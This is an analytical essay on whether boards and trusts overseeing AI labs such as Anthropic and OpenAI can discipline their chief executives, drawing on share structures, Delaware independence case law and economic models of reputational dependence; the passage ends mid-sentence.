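# Reputational dependence and the capacity of AI lab boards to check leadership

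## Who oversees AI labs and what checking a chief executive takes

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems. The best known in the West are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its subsidiary Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Each has a chief executive, and most have a board of directors with significant power on paper. This small group meets several times a year, hires the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can fire the chief executive if it loses confidence in them. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a further body above the board. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of Anthropic's directors. The term "oversight body" covers these boards and the bodies above them, along with board committees that hold formal power over a lab's leaders.

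The directors and trustees who oversee AI labs have careers elsewhere. They usually come from a professional community whose members know one another's work and hand out posts, funding, invitations and esteem, and they usually expect to keep working in it. That community may admire the lab's chief executive or rely on the lab for jobs and money. A director who votes against the chief executive could therefore hurt their own career, and a director who foresees this might not cast the vote. These motives matter only where a vote can change something, so this section first describes the powers that directors and trustees have.

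### Why a company has a board

The people who own a large company rarely run it. Thousands of shareholders cannot supervise a chief executive, who knows far more than they do about the business and may want things they don't, such as higher pay, an oversized company or a secure job after bad results. Economists call this the agency problem, in which one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has different aims and better information. The usual remedy is a board, which is small enough to follow the business and has the power to hire, pay and dismiss the chief executive.

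American corporate law requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide (the duty of care) and to put the company's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). Courts seldom second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and on reasonable information, so directors have a lot of freedom, including the freedom not to challenge a chief executive.

The stronger pressure on directors comes from whoever elects them. When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares, so the main forms of accountability all push boards towards stockholders' financial interests. Most companies are meant to work this way. Anthropic argued that AI is a harder case because of externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people who never dealt with the company.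 A board that solved the agency problem perfectly for shareholders could still approve a profitable product that endangered everyone else.

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that this legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. It tried to supply that accountability through the trust, which gives the election of directors to people who would not profit from the company.

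Oversight by trustees moves the agency problem up a level, because trustees are agents too. Their principal, roughly humanity over the long run, cannot vote them out or take them to court, and no share price shows how well they are doing. Trustees are kept to the job mostly by conscience and by the opinion of people they respect, so it matters who those people are.

### What formal independence means

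Stock exchanges try to keep boards from being too close to management by requiring most listed companies to have a majority of "independent" directors. The test for independence is fairly mechanical. On Nasdaq, a director generally fails it if the company employed them within the past three years, if it paid them more than $120,000 beyond their board fees in any year of that period, or if a close relative is one of its executives. A director also generally fails if their own firm does a large amount of business with the company. The board must then decide that no other relationship would interfere with the director's judgement.

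Nasdaq relaxes these requirements for a "controlled company", where one holder or group has more than half the voting power in electing directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report of October 2026, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board, and has used the exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the board's nominating and governance committee. Without the exemption, independent directors would do that committee's work.

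Nasdaq's specific tests of director independence cover jobs, payments and family ties. They don't cover whether a director and a chief executive came up through the same small field, drew on the same funders or have the same friends, or whether the director's next post depends on people who greatly admire the chief executive. Anthropic's rule that trustees hold no financial stake is stricter than Nasdaq's tests about money, but it doesn't cover these ties either. So a person can meet every published standard of independence and still have a lot to lose by voting against the chief executive.

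### The powers at Anthropic

Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The offering brought in new voting rules, which the company had laid out in October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.

Two shares matter most. The trust owns the only Class T share, which carries no economic value but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, on the first day of trading, that this majority is four of seven directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other three directors.

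The founders' majority is unusually durable. Issuing new stock cannot dilute it, and it does not depend on how much of the company the founders own (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares. Lichtenberg also reported that the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund are about 5% of the company. If so, each founder owns about 1.4% and the seven together own about a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of that, so they could end up with about 2% of the equity and still cast 50.1% of the general vote. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, Reuters reported, the board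 would split into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, which would make it slower for shareholders to replace the board.

The trust has five seats, four of them occupied in late October. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search, and the trustees have elected their own successors since then. Anthropic said when announcing a later appointment that they do this in consultation with the company. Terms last one year under the 2023 rules, so trustees who want to stay need their fellow trustees' support each year. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the selection of five such people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence,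 and both seem right.

Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, noted that Anthropic's October filing denied the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Trustees influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Before the offering, the company's charter also entitled them to advance warning of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A trustee who wanted to stop a dangerous release would have to persuade directors to stop it, or replace them with directors who would.

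#### Counting the votes

The trust's directors hold four of the seven board seats, a majority of one. In October, the other three directors included the two Amodei siblings. If those three opposed a motion to dismiss the chief executive before the full board, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote for it. The motion would fail if even one of them was unconvinced, conflicted, or unwilling to have the fight. The trustees could remove that director and elect another, but only if they were willing to have the same fight themselves.

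The margin was thinner still in the autumn of 2026, because one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found that under the charter in force in early October the chief executive breaks a tied vote if he is also a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. With six directors sitting, three from the trust and three not, a tie was a realistic outcome, which the trustees could have avoided by filling the seat. On a question like whether to release a model, an even split would have gone the way Dario Amodei wanted. In a vote on his own dismissal, the conflict rule should have taken away his casting vote. But a tied motion does not pass, so the trust's directors would also have needed him to abstain or one of the other two non-trust directors to change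 sides.

#### Changing the trust

The powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are limited by the rules for changing them. In 2023 Anthropic described two ordinary routes for amending the trust, by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It also described a third route, in which a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained seats. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, describes the same override. Anthropic explained the override by saying that the structure was an experiment and that such things are rarely right the first time.

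Critics have examined this clause closely. An early essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, also noted that, under the lawyers' account, the company and groups of stockholders with large, long-standing holdings may enforce the trust agreement. Those are largely the parties the trust exists to check. Outsiders also could not tell from the charter how strong the override was. Loops found no provision in the pre-offering version that let other shareholders overrule the trust, and inferred that the mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

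Anthropic's October filing describes a further class of stock, Class E, for employees other than the founders, with votes on a limited set of matters and no economic rights. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the power to override the trust has moved from outside investors, who are usually seen as the threat to a safety mission, to people who work for or alongside the chief executive. How much this matters depends on how staff would respond to a clash between the trustees and the founders. They might not react to an obscure dispute over a safety procedure, but they would react to a dismissal.

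On my reading, the trust has a real and unusual power to change who holds four board seats without anyone's approval. But I don't think it can count on keeping that power through a conflict where the founders and most of the staff oppose it.

### The powers at OpenAI

OpenAI took its present form in October 2025, when it converted its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker reported that the Foundation has the formal authority to appoint and remove every director of the company. Its control comes from that authority rather than from its 26% stake. Anthropic's trust has similar authority over only four seats. The Foundation's directors, like Anthropic's trustees, choose their own successors.

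State attorneys general had a say in OpenAI's conversion because they supervise charities. OpenAI began as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and operating in California, and the attorneys general of both states reviewed the conversion before agreeing, with conditions, not to oppose it. In a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, OpenAI confirmed the Foundation's power over the company's directors and gave the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures. The committee can even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI's undertakings to Delaware overlap with these, but also commit the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security, and require OpenAI to notify the attorney general of significant changes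 to its governance.

OpenAI has a committee with a written power to stop a release, whereas Frazier could find no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for management to defer to the board on such a decision. Another difference is that a public official can hold OpenAI to its undertakings. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, with two members as of October 2026, but the committee's authority comes from the board.

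OpenAI's weak point is that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so using their power to remove the company's directors could mean removing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But she worried that people on both boards would be dazzled by the potential profits. OpenAI has partly addressed this by having the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board, and another Foundation director, Paul Christiano, attend the company's board meetings without a vote. The two can raise concerns but cannot carry a vote of the Foundation's board on their own.

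The order in which people review a decision also matters. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can step in, but it would be overruling a decision that the chief executive's side had already framed, probably with a launch date set. Aprill also complained that outsiders can hardly judge how well any of this works, because OpenAI does not have to disclose much of it.

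### Where the founders elect everyone

At the other large labs, who sits on the board matters much less. Shares with extra votes let founders sell most of a company and still control it. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of all companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

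Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, held about 61% of its votes in 2025, so he could decide whether a director who tried to remove him kept their seat. xAI is in a similar position under Elon Musk, who merged it into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Directors at such companies still have legal duties to the other shareholders, and they can object, resign, or take their objections public. But even brave, well-chosen directors cannot make a dismissal hold against a chief executive with a majority of the votes.

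Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, differs slightly. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held a little over half the votes in 2025, but neither is chief executive. The board can discipline the chief executive if the founders accept it, so their opinion is decisive. Google DeepMind's head reports within Alphabet and has no separate board that could overrule the parent company.

Anthropic now falls between Meta and OpenAI, since its founders control three board seats and the general vote while the trust controls the majority of the board. That leaves Anthropic and OpenAI as the two labs where overseers' character and attachments could plausibly decide whether anyone checks the chief executive.

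### What discipline takes

Discipline here means any act against a chief executive's wishes that has negative consequences, from recording an objection to blocking a release to dismissal. An oversight body needs five things to take the stronger measures.

1. Information. Directors are part-timers and learn most of what they know from management. They have to find out that something is wrong, early enough and in enough detail to defend a decision in public. Rights to advance notice, a committee with its own access to staff, and employees who will talk to directors all help.
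2. A legal power that fits the problem. The trust can replace directors but cannot itself stop a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model, but removing the chief executive is a matter for the company's board.
3. Enough votes. At Anthropic this means four out of seven if the directors outside the trust's control resist. An empty seat can be as good as a vote for the chief executive.
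4. Willing directors. Each of the people whose votes are necessary has to prefer acting to not acting, after counting what it will cost them personally.
5. A decision that survives the reaction. Staff can threaten to leave, and investors and partners can withhold money or computing power. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and four days later he was back, after which most of the directors who had removed him left.

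A body that lacks any one of these will probably fail, so it is hard to tell from outside why a board did nothing. The directors may be satisfied with the chief executive, or they may lack information or votes. They may also be sure that their decision would be reversed within a week, which makes them less willing to act, since few people will make a large personal sacrifice for a vote that won't last. A board's passivity is therefore weak evidence that its members feared for their standing, and the defeat of a board that did act is better evidence of its inability to make a decision last than of its members' courage or lack of it.

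Law and share structure largely determine whether a board has the legal power and the votes to discipline a chief executive. Whether directors are willing to do so depends on the directors themselves, and the stock exchange's independence test catches only some of the things that might weaken their willingness. It is an open question whether directors who rely on one professional community for their posts, income and esteem are less willing to discipline a chief executive whom that community admires, employs or depends on.

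## What reputational dependence is and how it differs from money, friendship and loyalty

Reputational dependence is the degree to which a director's future posts, income and esteem depend on other people's judgement. A retired billionaire who doesn't care what anyone thinks has very little, while a 35-year-old policy researcher on a two-year fellowship has a great deal.

Reputational concentration is how unevenly a director's dependence is spread across communities. The researcher's concentration is high if nearly all her prospects lie among AI safety researchers and their funders, and low if she could as easily find work in government, a university, a law firm or a newspaper.

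Neither definition mentions the chief executive. A director can rely entirely on a community that has never heard of the chief executive or strongly dislikes him. Coming from the same world as the chief executive therefore doesn't by itself show that a director won't stand up to him, because people in that world might want the chief executive gone.

### Other reasons to go easy on a chief executive

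Most real directors have several motives at once, so it helps to imagine directors who have only one each.

- A retired judge owns $2 million of the lab's shares. She joined the board before the chief executive arrived, had never met him, and wants no further posts. If she protects him, it is because she thinks his departure would sink the share price. She has a financial interest.
- A retired surgeon with no shares has sat on the board for five years when the company hires, as chief executive, the man she shared a flat with at university. She has a social tie.
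- A search firm recruits a retired auditor a year after the chief executive took office. The two are strangers and the auditor has no ambitions left. He is a co-opted director all the same, and researchers who study co-option count people like him because chief executives usually have some say in who joins.
- A clinic that the chief executive paid for once saved another director's daughter. The two had never met, and there is nothing more he can do for her. She feels gratitude.
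- An elderly economist with money of her own thinks, as the chief executive does, that the lab must stay ahead of less careful rivals. She votes to keep him because she thinks he is right. They have a shared belief.
- A young researcher has no shares, joined before the chief executive, has never met him, owes him nothing and thinks he is reckless. But the people who award fellowships in her field admire him and would hold a vote against him against her. She has reputational dependence.

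If nobody could ever find out how the directors voted, the young researcher would have little left to fear, but the judge would still lose money, the surgeon would still mind turning on a friend, and the economist would still disagree with the motion. Reputational dependence requires that other people can find out what the director did. It concerns what people will do for the director in future, whereas gratitude concerns what they have already done. The director depends on third parties, so a chief executive can benefit from this dependence without knowing that the director exists.

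Co-option differs from the other items on the list because it records only whether a director joined the board after the chief executive took office. It matters because such a director is more likely to be grateful to the chief executive, friendly with them or like-minded, but studies that find an effect of co-option usually don't show which of these explains it.

Shared belief is the hardest motive to distinguish from reputational dependence. A director who keeps a chief executive because she thinks he is doing well is doing her job, but her vote looks the same as that of a director who is afraid to oppose him. The same community can produce both, because the people who hand out jobs in a field also shape what newcomers believe. Protections such as a secret ballot or a guaranteed income would help only the director who is afraid.

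### A simple measure

The calculation below uses made-up numbers to show how dependence differs from concentration. Nobody has measured these quantities for real directors.

Each community has a weight, w, equal to its share of the director's dependence, so the weights add up to 1. Each community also has a score, s, between −1 and +1, for how its members would judge the director for disciplining this chief executive, compared with doing nothing. A score of −1 means they would punish the director as hard as they could, and +1 means they would reward the director as much as they could.

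Expected effect = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Concentration = w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …

The sum of the squared weights equals 1 when a director relies on a single community and falls as the weights even out. Economists use the same formula to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

| Director | Weights | Scores | Expected effect | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies mostly on a field that admires the chief executive | 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.6 and +0.2 | −0.52 | 0.82 |
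| Relies mostly on a field that wants him gone | 0.9 and 0.1 | +0.6 and +0.2 | +0.56 | 0.82 |
| Relies equally on four communities that admire him | 0.25 each | −0.6 each | −0.60 | 0.25 |

The directors with a concentration of 0.82 face pushes in opposite directions. The director with the lowest concentration faces the strongest push against acting, because all four communities agree. A director's personal loss is the expected effect multiplied by how much the director depends on other people's judgement. For the retired billionaire, that loss is close to zero whatever the scores.

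Concentration does affect risk, because a director can't know in advance how each community will react. Suppose each community's score is uncertain, with the same average m and standard deviation σ (a measure of how far the outcome is likely to stray from the average), and that the communities react independently. The expected effect is then m whatever the weights, since they add up to 1. The variance of the total is σ² times the concentration, so its standard deviation is σ times the square root of the concentration.

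With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the director bears about 91% of the risk of someone who relies on a single community (the square root of 0.82 is about 0.91). With four equal weights, the figure is 50%. Good luck in one community tends to offset bad luck in another, as it does for an investor who owns shares in several companies.

Risk may still affect the vote. A cautious director will lean towards the choice with more predictable consequences, which is usually doing nothing, since outsiders seldom hear about a motion that nobody proposed. But if the director's community already knows that something has gone wrong at the lab, keeping quiet is also risky.

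The assumption that communities react independently often fails, because their members may overlap, read the same coverage, share a large funder or take their opinions from the same few people. If every pair of communities has a correlation of r, the standard deviation becomes σ times the square root of r + (1 − r) × concentration. At a correlation of 0.5, the director with two unequal communities bears 95% of the maximum risk and the director with four equal ones bears 79%. At a correlation of 1, relying on four communities is as risky as relying on one. A trustee who is active in AI research, technology investing and technology philanthropy in the same city may therefore have fewer independent sources of standing than appear on their CV. Communities can also react in opposite ways. If national security officials approve of a dismissal for the same reasons that investors hate it, a director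 who relies on both is partly protected.

### The argument, step by step

The worry about lab overseers can now be written as an argument.

1. Directors value their standing.
2. One community supplies most of a particular director's standing.
3. That community would punish the director for disciplining this chief executive.
4. The director foresees this.
5. So the director is less willing to discipline the chief executive than an otherwise similar person who doesn't rely on that community.

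Few people would dispute that directors value their standing, though some value it much more than others. A director's CV and list of past funders will often show whether one community supplies most of that standing. It is less certain that directors can predict how that community will react to their decisions, because people misjudge each other's reactions. A director who overestimates the community's anger will hold back unnecessarily.

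The claim that the community would punish discipline matters most, because a director with the same reliance and foresight would be more willing to act if the community would applaud instead. It is also the hardest claim to check beforehand, since it concerns people's reaction to something that hasn't happened, for reasons they may never fully learn. A community's opinion also depends on the occasion. AI researchers who would be furious if a board dismissed a chief executive over vague complaints about candour might demand the dismissal if he had hidden a failed safety test. A score therefore applies only to a particular community, chief executive and occasion. Economists' models of reputation are largely attempts to work out when that score is positive.

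When a director's reputation depends on one community, that community's judgment is decisive and the director has no other community to turn to. Depending on several communities gives no relief, however, if all of them admire the chief executive.

A director who is "less willing" to act may still do so out of duty, anger or conviction. Studies of boards that share a network with the chief executive are needed to measure how large the effect is in practice.

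### When the chief executive pays for the field

Suppose two AI labs each have an AI safety researcher on the board. Both researchers get nine-tenths of their standing from the safety field and their salaries from universities. Neither owns shares or has met their lab's chief executive, and both joined the board before he arrived. The only difference is that the first lab's chief executive personally funds half of the field's research posts, while the second lab's funds none.

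Each director discovers that the chief executive concealed a failed safety test, and considers a motion to dismiss him. At the second lab, the field would probably be grateful to a director who acted. At the first, some of the director's friends and former students could lose their jobs if the chief executive took offence and withdrew his money. They could resent the director without being corrupt, because they know the good that money has done, will hear the chief executive's side, and may believe that the field is worth more than one concealed test. The score might be +0.6 at the second lab and −0.4 at the first, although the two directors' CVs, concentration and independence are identical.

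Funding doesn't guarantee a negative score. Some researchers funded by a chief executive worry about looking bought and might criticize him especially harshly in public. A field can also protect a chief executive who has never funded it, because he employs its graduates or its members think he is brilliant. But anyone who wants to know which way a director's community will push needs to ask who funds the community as well as who pays the director.

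### Stanford professors and Stanford donors

American judges have considered a real case much like that of the first lab. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have debated for decades when a director is too close to a colleague to judge them. The issue usually comes up when a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, often over the chief executive's conduct. A company's board normally decides whether it sues, so a judge has to ask whether enough of the directors could consider the suit impartially, which is close to asking whether they could discipline the chief executive.

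The software company Oracle missed its forecasts in early 2001. Its chief executive, Larry Ellison, had sold about $894 million of shares weeks earlier, and three other directors had sold smaller amounts. Stockholders alleged insider trading. Oracle gave two new directors, Hector Garcia-Molina and Joseph Grundfest, full authority to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. Their lawyers interviewed seventy witnesses, and the two directors recommended in a 1,110-page report that Oracle drop the case.

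Both men were tenured professors at Stanford University. One of the accused directors, Michael Boskin, was also a tenured professor there and had taught Grundfest. Another, Donald Lucas, had given Stanford $4.1 million and chaired a family foundation that had given it $11.7 million more. The Stanford institute where Grundfest was a senior fellow had a conference centre named after Lucas. Ellison's medical foundation had paid or pledged nearly $10 million to Stanford, and he had been discussing a $170 million scholarship programme with the university.

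Strine (2003), the judge in *In re Oracle Corp. Consolidated Derivative Litigation*, refused to let the two professors end the suit, although he was satisfied that neither had reason to fear for his livelihood, since both had tenure and neither had to raise money for Stanford. In earlier cases, judges had considered university presidents, whose jobs do involve raising money. One president was found not to be independent after soliciting $25 million from a chief executive, while another was found independent although his university had received over $1 million from the chief executive in question. Strine extended the concern to professors. He argued that directors belong to institutions with unwritten rules, and that breaking one may lead to "a loss of standing in the institution" even when they keep their jobs. He also saw no reason to assume that directors are unusually brave about such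 things.

That is very nearly reputational dependence, but Strine's reasoning rests on collegiality and esteem and leaves out future posts. He noticed that a tenured professor might still hope to become provost, but gave the possibility no weight. Future posts are probably the larger part of reputational dependence for most lab overseers, who don't have tenure.

The committee told Strine that it hadn't known how much the accused men had donated, and that nobody can defer to a donor they don't know about. This amounts to denying that the director foresees the punishment. Strine found it hard to believe of people who worked among the evidence of those gifts. He thought the ties could bias Grundfest "in either a tougher or laxer direction", and did not infer that he would go easier on his old teacher. But he found that the ties would be on Grundfest's mind, which was enough to rule against the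 committee because it had to prove its independence. In the terms used above, he found heavy reliance but did not determine the sign of the score.

Strine also thought that it is easier to refuse a colleague something he wants than to accuse him of wrongdoing. If so, directors become more reluctant to discipline a colleague as the discipline gets more severe, and a director who would record an objection might not vote for a dismissal. Strine noted that neither side had cited any social science on how people behave inside institutions, so his opinion is good evidence that an experienced judge found the mechanism plausible, but no evidence of how strong it is.

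### When judges count on reputation

Less than a year later, Delaware's Supreme Court took a much more hopeful view of reputation. Martha Stewart, whose company sold magazines and household goods under her name, was accused of illegally trading another company's shares. A stockholder wanted Stewart's company to sue her. Stewart and the company's president clearly couldn't judge that request impartially, so the stockholder had to cast doubt on only one of the other four directors. One of them, Darla Moore, had attended a wedding reception with Stewart, and a *Fortune* article had described their friendship. Stewart also held 94% of the company's votes.

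Veasey (2004), in *Beam v. Stewart*, held that none of this was enough. Friendship could disqualify a director only if the director would rather risk their own reputation than the friendship. He thought few outside directors would, since they have a lot invested in their reputations. The lower court had reasoned the same way about another director, Arthur Martinez, a former head of the retailer Sears who sat on four prominent boards and whose career depended on a reputation for careful oversight.

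For Martinez this is plausible. The people who fill seats on the boards of large companies would presumably think less of a director who covered for a friend, so protecting his reputation also meant doing his duty. Veasey's test treats reputation and the relationship as competing concerns. It fails for a director whose reputation depends on people who admire the accused, because acting would put both at risk and keeping quiet would risk neither.

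The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Oracle committee had to prove its own independence, and stockholders' lawyers had been able to question its members and demand documents. In the Stewart case, the court presumed the directors were independent, and the stockholder had to rebut that presumption with facts gathered before any such questioning. Veasey acknowledged that this difference alone may decide a case. The Stewart ruling still made it hard for later stockholders to rebut the presumption by pointing to personal ties. Potter Anderson (2017), a Delaware law firm, called successful examples "exceedingly rare".

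### A career owed to a family

Most cases in which stockholders did succeed involved a debt to a particular person. In a 2015 decision, *Delaware County Employees v. Sanchez*, the Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director who had been a friend of the company's chairman for half a century. KMK Law's *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Friendly Directors' Independence* noted that the director's main job and his brother's job were both at a company over which the chairman had substantial influence. According to The Race to the Bottom's *Director Independence and Reversing Beam v. Stewart (Part 2)*, the court told judges to consider such ties together and described the allegations in *Beam v. Stewart* as "thin".

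*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries that killed three people. The chief executive, Paul Kruse, came from the family that had long run the company. The lower court had found that seven of the fifteen directors could not judge him impartially, so the suit depended on whether an eighth, W.J. Rankin, could. Rankin had started as an assistant to Kruse's father and had risen over 28 years to chief financial officer, according to StudyBuddy Pro's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case summary for law students. The family backed his career and his place on the board, and a local fundraising campaign led to a building being named after him (Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* lists these among the court's reasons). The Supreme Court found this reason enough to doubt that Rankin could be impartial, and let the suit go on.

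Rankin's case is mostly one of gratitude for past help from the chief executive's family. The building comes closer to reputational dependence, because it reflects the regard of a whole town in which the Kruses were important. But the judges treated it as another thing he owed the family. Strine, by then Delaware's chief justice, wrote the opinions in both *Sanchez* and *Marchand*, so much of the willingness to give weight to social ties in these cases comes from one judge.

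None of the three decisions involved a director who had no link to the person under suspicion and whose only difficulty was what other people would think. The Stanford case came closest, but even there the accused included Grundfest's former teacher.

### The 2025 presumption

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature made it harder to challenge the independence of directors at companies with shares on a national stock exchange. If the board has found that a director meets the exchange's independence tests, a judge must presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which the director is not a party. The presumption is described as "heightened" in the amended text, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. A stockholder can rebut it only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the transaction or a material relationship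 with someone who does. Being nominated or elected by an interested person does not, by itself, count against a director.

Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the amendments in February 2026 (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21*, 2026), and the Court of Chancery first applied the presumption in June. The board of Fidelity National Financial, an insurance company, had awarded its founder and chairman, William Foley, $50 million in shares. In *Ayers v. Foley*, Will (2026) dismissed the claims about that award because the stockholder hadn't overcome the presumption for the directors whom the board had found independent. He had pointed to the seats they shared with Foley on other boards, their common investments and their business ties. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144* (Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues, 2026), Will interpreted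 "substantial" as requiring serious facts, so many trivial facts together would not be enough. She also held that the presumption applies wherever Delaware judges assess independence, not only to the conflicted deals that the legislature mainly had in mind.

In August the same judge decided a messier case, *Dodiya v. Franklin* (Will, 2026). The chief executive of Whole Earth Brands, a sweetener company, had leaked confidential information to his father's firm, which then bid for the company. The board suspended him but later gave him access to sensitive material again while it was still negotiating with his father. Will found the process so poor that the deal lost the new statutory protection at that stage. She let claims for breach of duty proceed only against the chief executive and a director who had secretly arranged a $1.4 million consulting payment for himself. She treated the other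 directors as disinterested and dismissed the claims against them. A board can therefore fail badly to restrain its chief executive even when the law regards most of its members as impartial.

The change matters for Anthropic, which joined Nasdaq in November 2026, because a stockholder who challenged a director its board has found independent would now have to overcome the heightened presumption. Nasdaq's specific tests cover jobs, payments and family, so both safety researchers in the thought experiment would pass, even though one sits on the board of a lab whose chief executive funds half the field.

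The statute's definitions may offer a way around this. A "material interest" includes avoiding a detriment that would reasonably be expected to impair a director's objectivity, and losing one's standing in a profession is a detriment. But a stockholder would have to prove the loss with specific facts about how a particular community would react, before any vote had taken place. The argument about lab overseers depends mostly on the same claim, which would be at least as hard to establish in court. The stockholder in *Ayers* lost even though there were direct ties to the founder to point to.

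It is unsettled how the presumption affects a committee like Oracle's, which traditionally had to prove its own independence. Grundfest and Garcia-Molina would probably have passed the exchange tests, because they were not Stanford executives and Oracle paid them only as directors. If the presumption had applied to them, stockholders would have needed evidence of the Stanford connections at the outset, but most of those connections came to light only when the stockholders' lawyers went looking for them.

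## When a reputation rewards discipline and when it punishes it

The worry about lab overseers depends mostly on the premise that a director's community would punish them for disciplining the chief executive. Early economic theory of the modern corporation assumed nearly the opposite, that concern for reputation makes outside directors do their job.

*Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* (Fama, 1980) argues that a large company's shareholders have little reason to watch it closely because they spread their money across many companies. Fama thought the job market was the main thing keeping managers honest, because a manager whose company does badly will earn less later. The top managers might still take control of the board and agree to enrich themselves, but outside directors make this less likely. Fama called these directors "professional referees" and expected the market for their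 services to pay them according to how well they refereed, much as an auditor's income depends on a reputation for not giving in to management. But he expected this only if the markets surrounding the company are highly developed.

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, explained how reputation could reward discipline. Most outside directors at the time ran other large organisations, and what they earned there mattered far more to them than their board fees. A board seat let them show employers that they were good at checking other people's decisions. This was convincing only if bad directors lost something. Fama and Jensen thought they did, because a company with a feeble board would eventually become the target of a hostile takeover, which would damage the directors' standing elsewhere. Delaware's judges reasoned similarly when they trusted Martha Stewart's directors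 to value their reputations above her friendship.

This argument depends on someone being able to punish a lax board, but no raider can buy control of Anthropic or OpenAI against the wishes of the people who now hold it. Fama and Jensen thought the same absence of takeovers explained why nonprofit boards contain few insiders, choose their own successors, and consist largely of unpaid donors, whose gifts of money or time show that they take the job seriously. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also choose their own successors, but their members usually qualify through expertise or experience rather than donations. Without a takeover threat or a donor's stake, a member's reputation matters more as an incentive, and its effect depends on what the people who judge that member want.

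Fama and Jensen also thought it natural for managers to nominate the outside directors when a company's internal controls work well. When those controls work poorly, this practice lets chief executives decide who can have a career as an outside director.

### Who fills the next vacancy

In *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance* (2014, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2016), Levit and Malenko asked what happens when some of the people who fill board seats want a tough director and others want a friendly one. They had to explain why directors who opposed management gained seats elsewhere in some studies and lost them in others.

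Their model has two identical companies, each with a board of several directors, and it runs in two stages.

1. Each director votes on a proposal to shift power from the chief executive to the shareholders, for instance by giving the job of chairing the board to someone else. The proposal passes if enough directors support it. Outsiders can see whether it passed but not who voted for it.
2. One director at either company may then have to leave for an unrelated reason, such as illness. Whoever now holds power at that company picks the replacement, who can be a director of the other company or a newcomer. Shareholders want someone who seems tough on management, and a chief executive wants someone who seems friendly.

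Directors differ privately in how much they favour shareholder control, perhaps because they have different motives or disagree about what is good for the company. All of them would like another seat, for the prestige and contacts as much as the pay. Outsiders see only the result of the vote, so everyone on a board that passed the proposal looks tougher than an unknown newcomer, and everyone on a board that rejected it looks friendlier to management.

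A director's decision then comes down to three numbers. D is how much she personally wants the proposal to pass, and is negative if she would rather it failed. V is the value of another seat, multiplied by the chance that the other company has a vacancy and picks her from among her colleagues. The last number, t, is the probability that shareholders end up in control of the other company. A tough reputation is worth Vt to her and a friendly one is worth V(1 − t), so she votes for the proposal if

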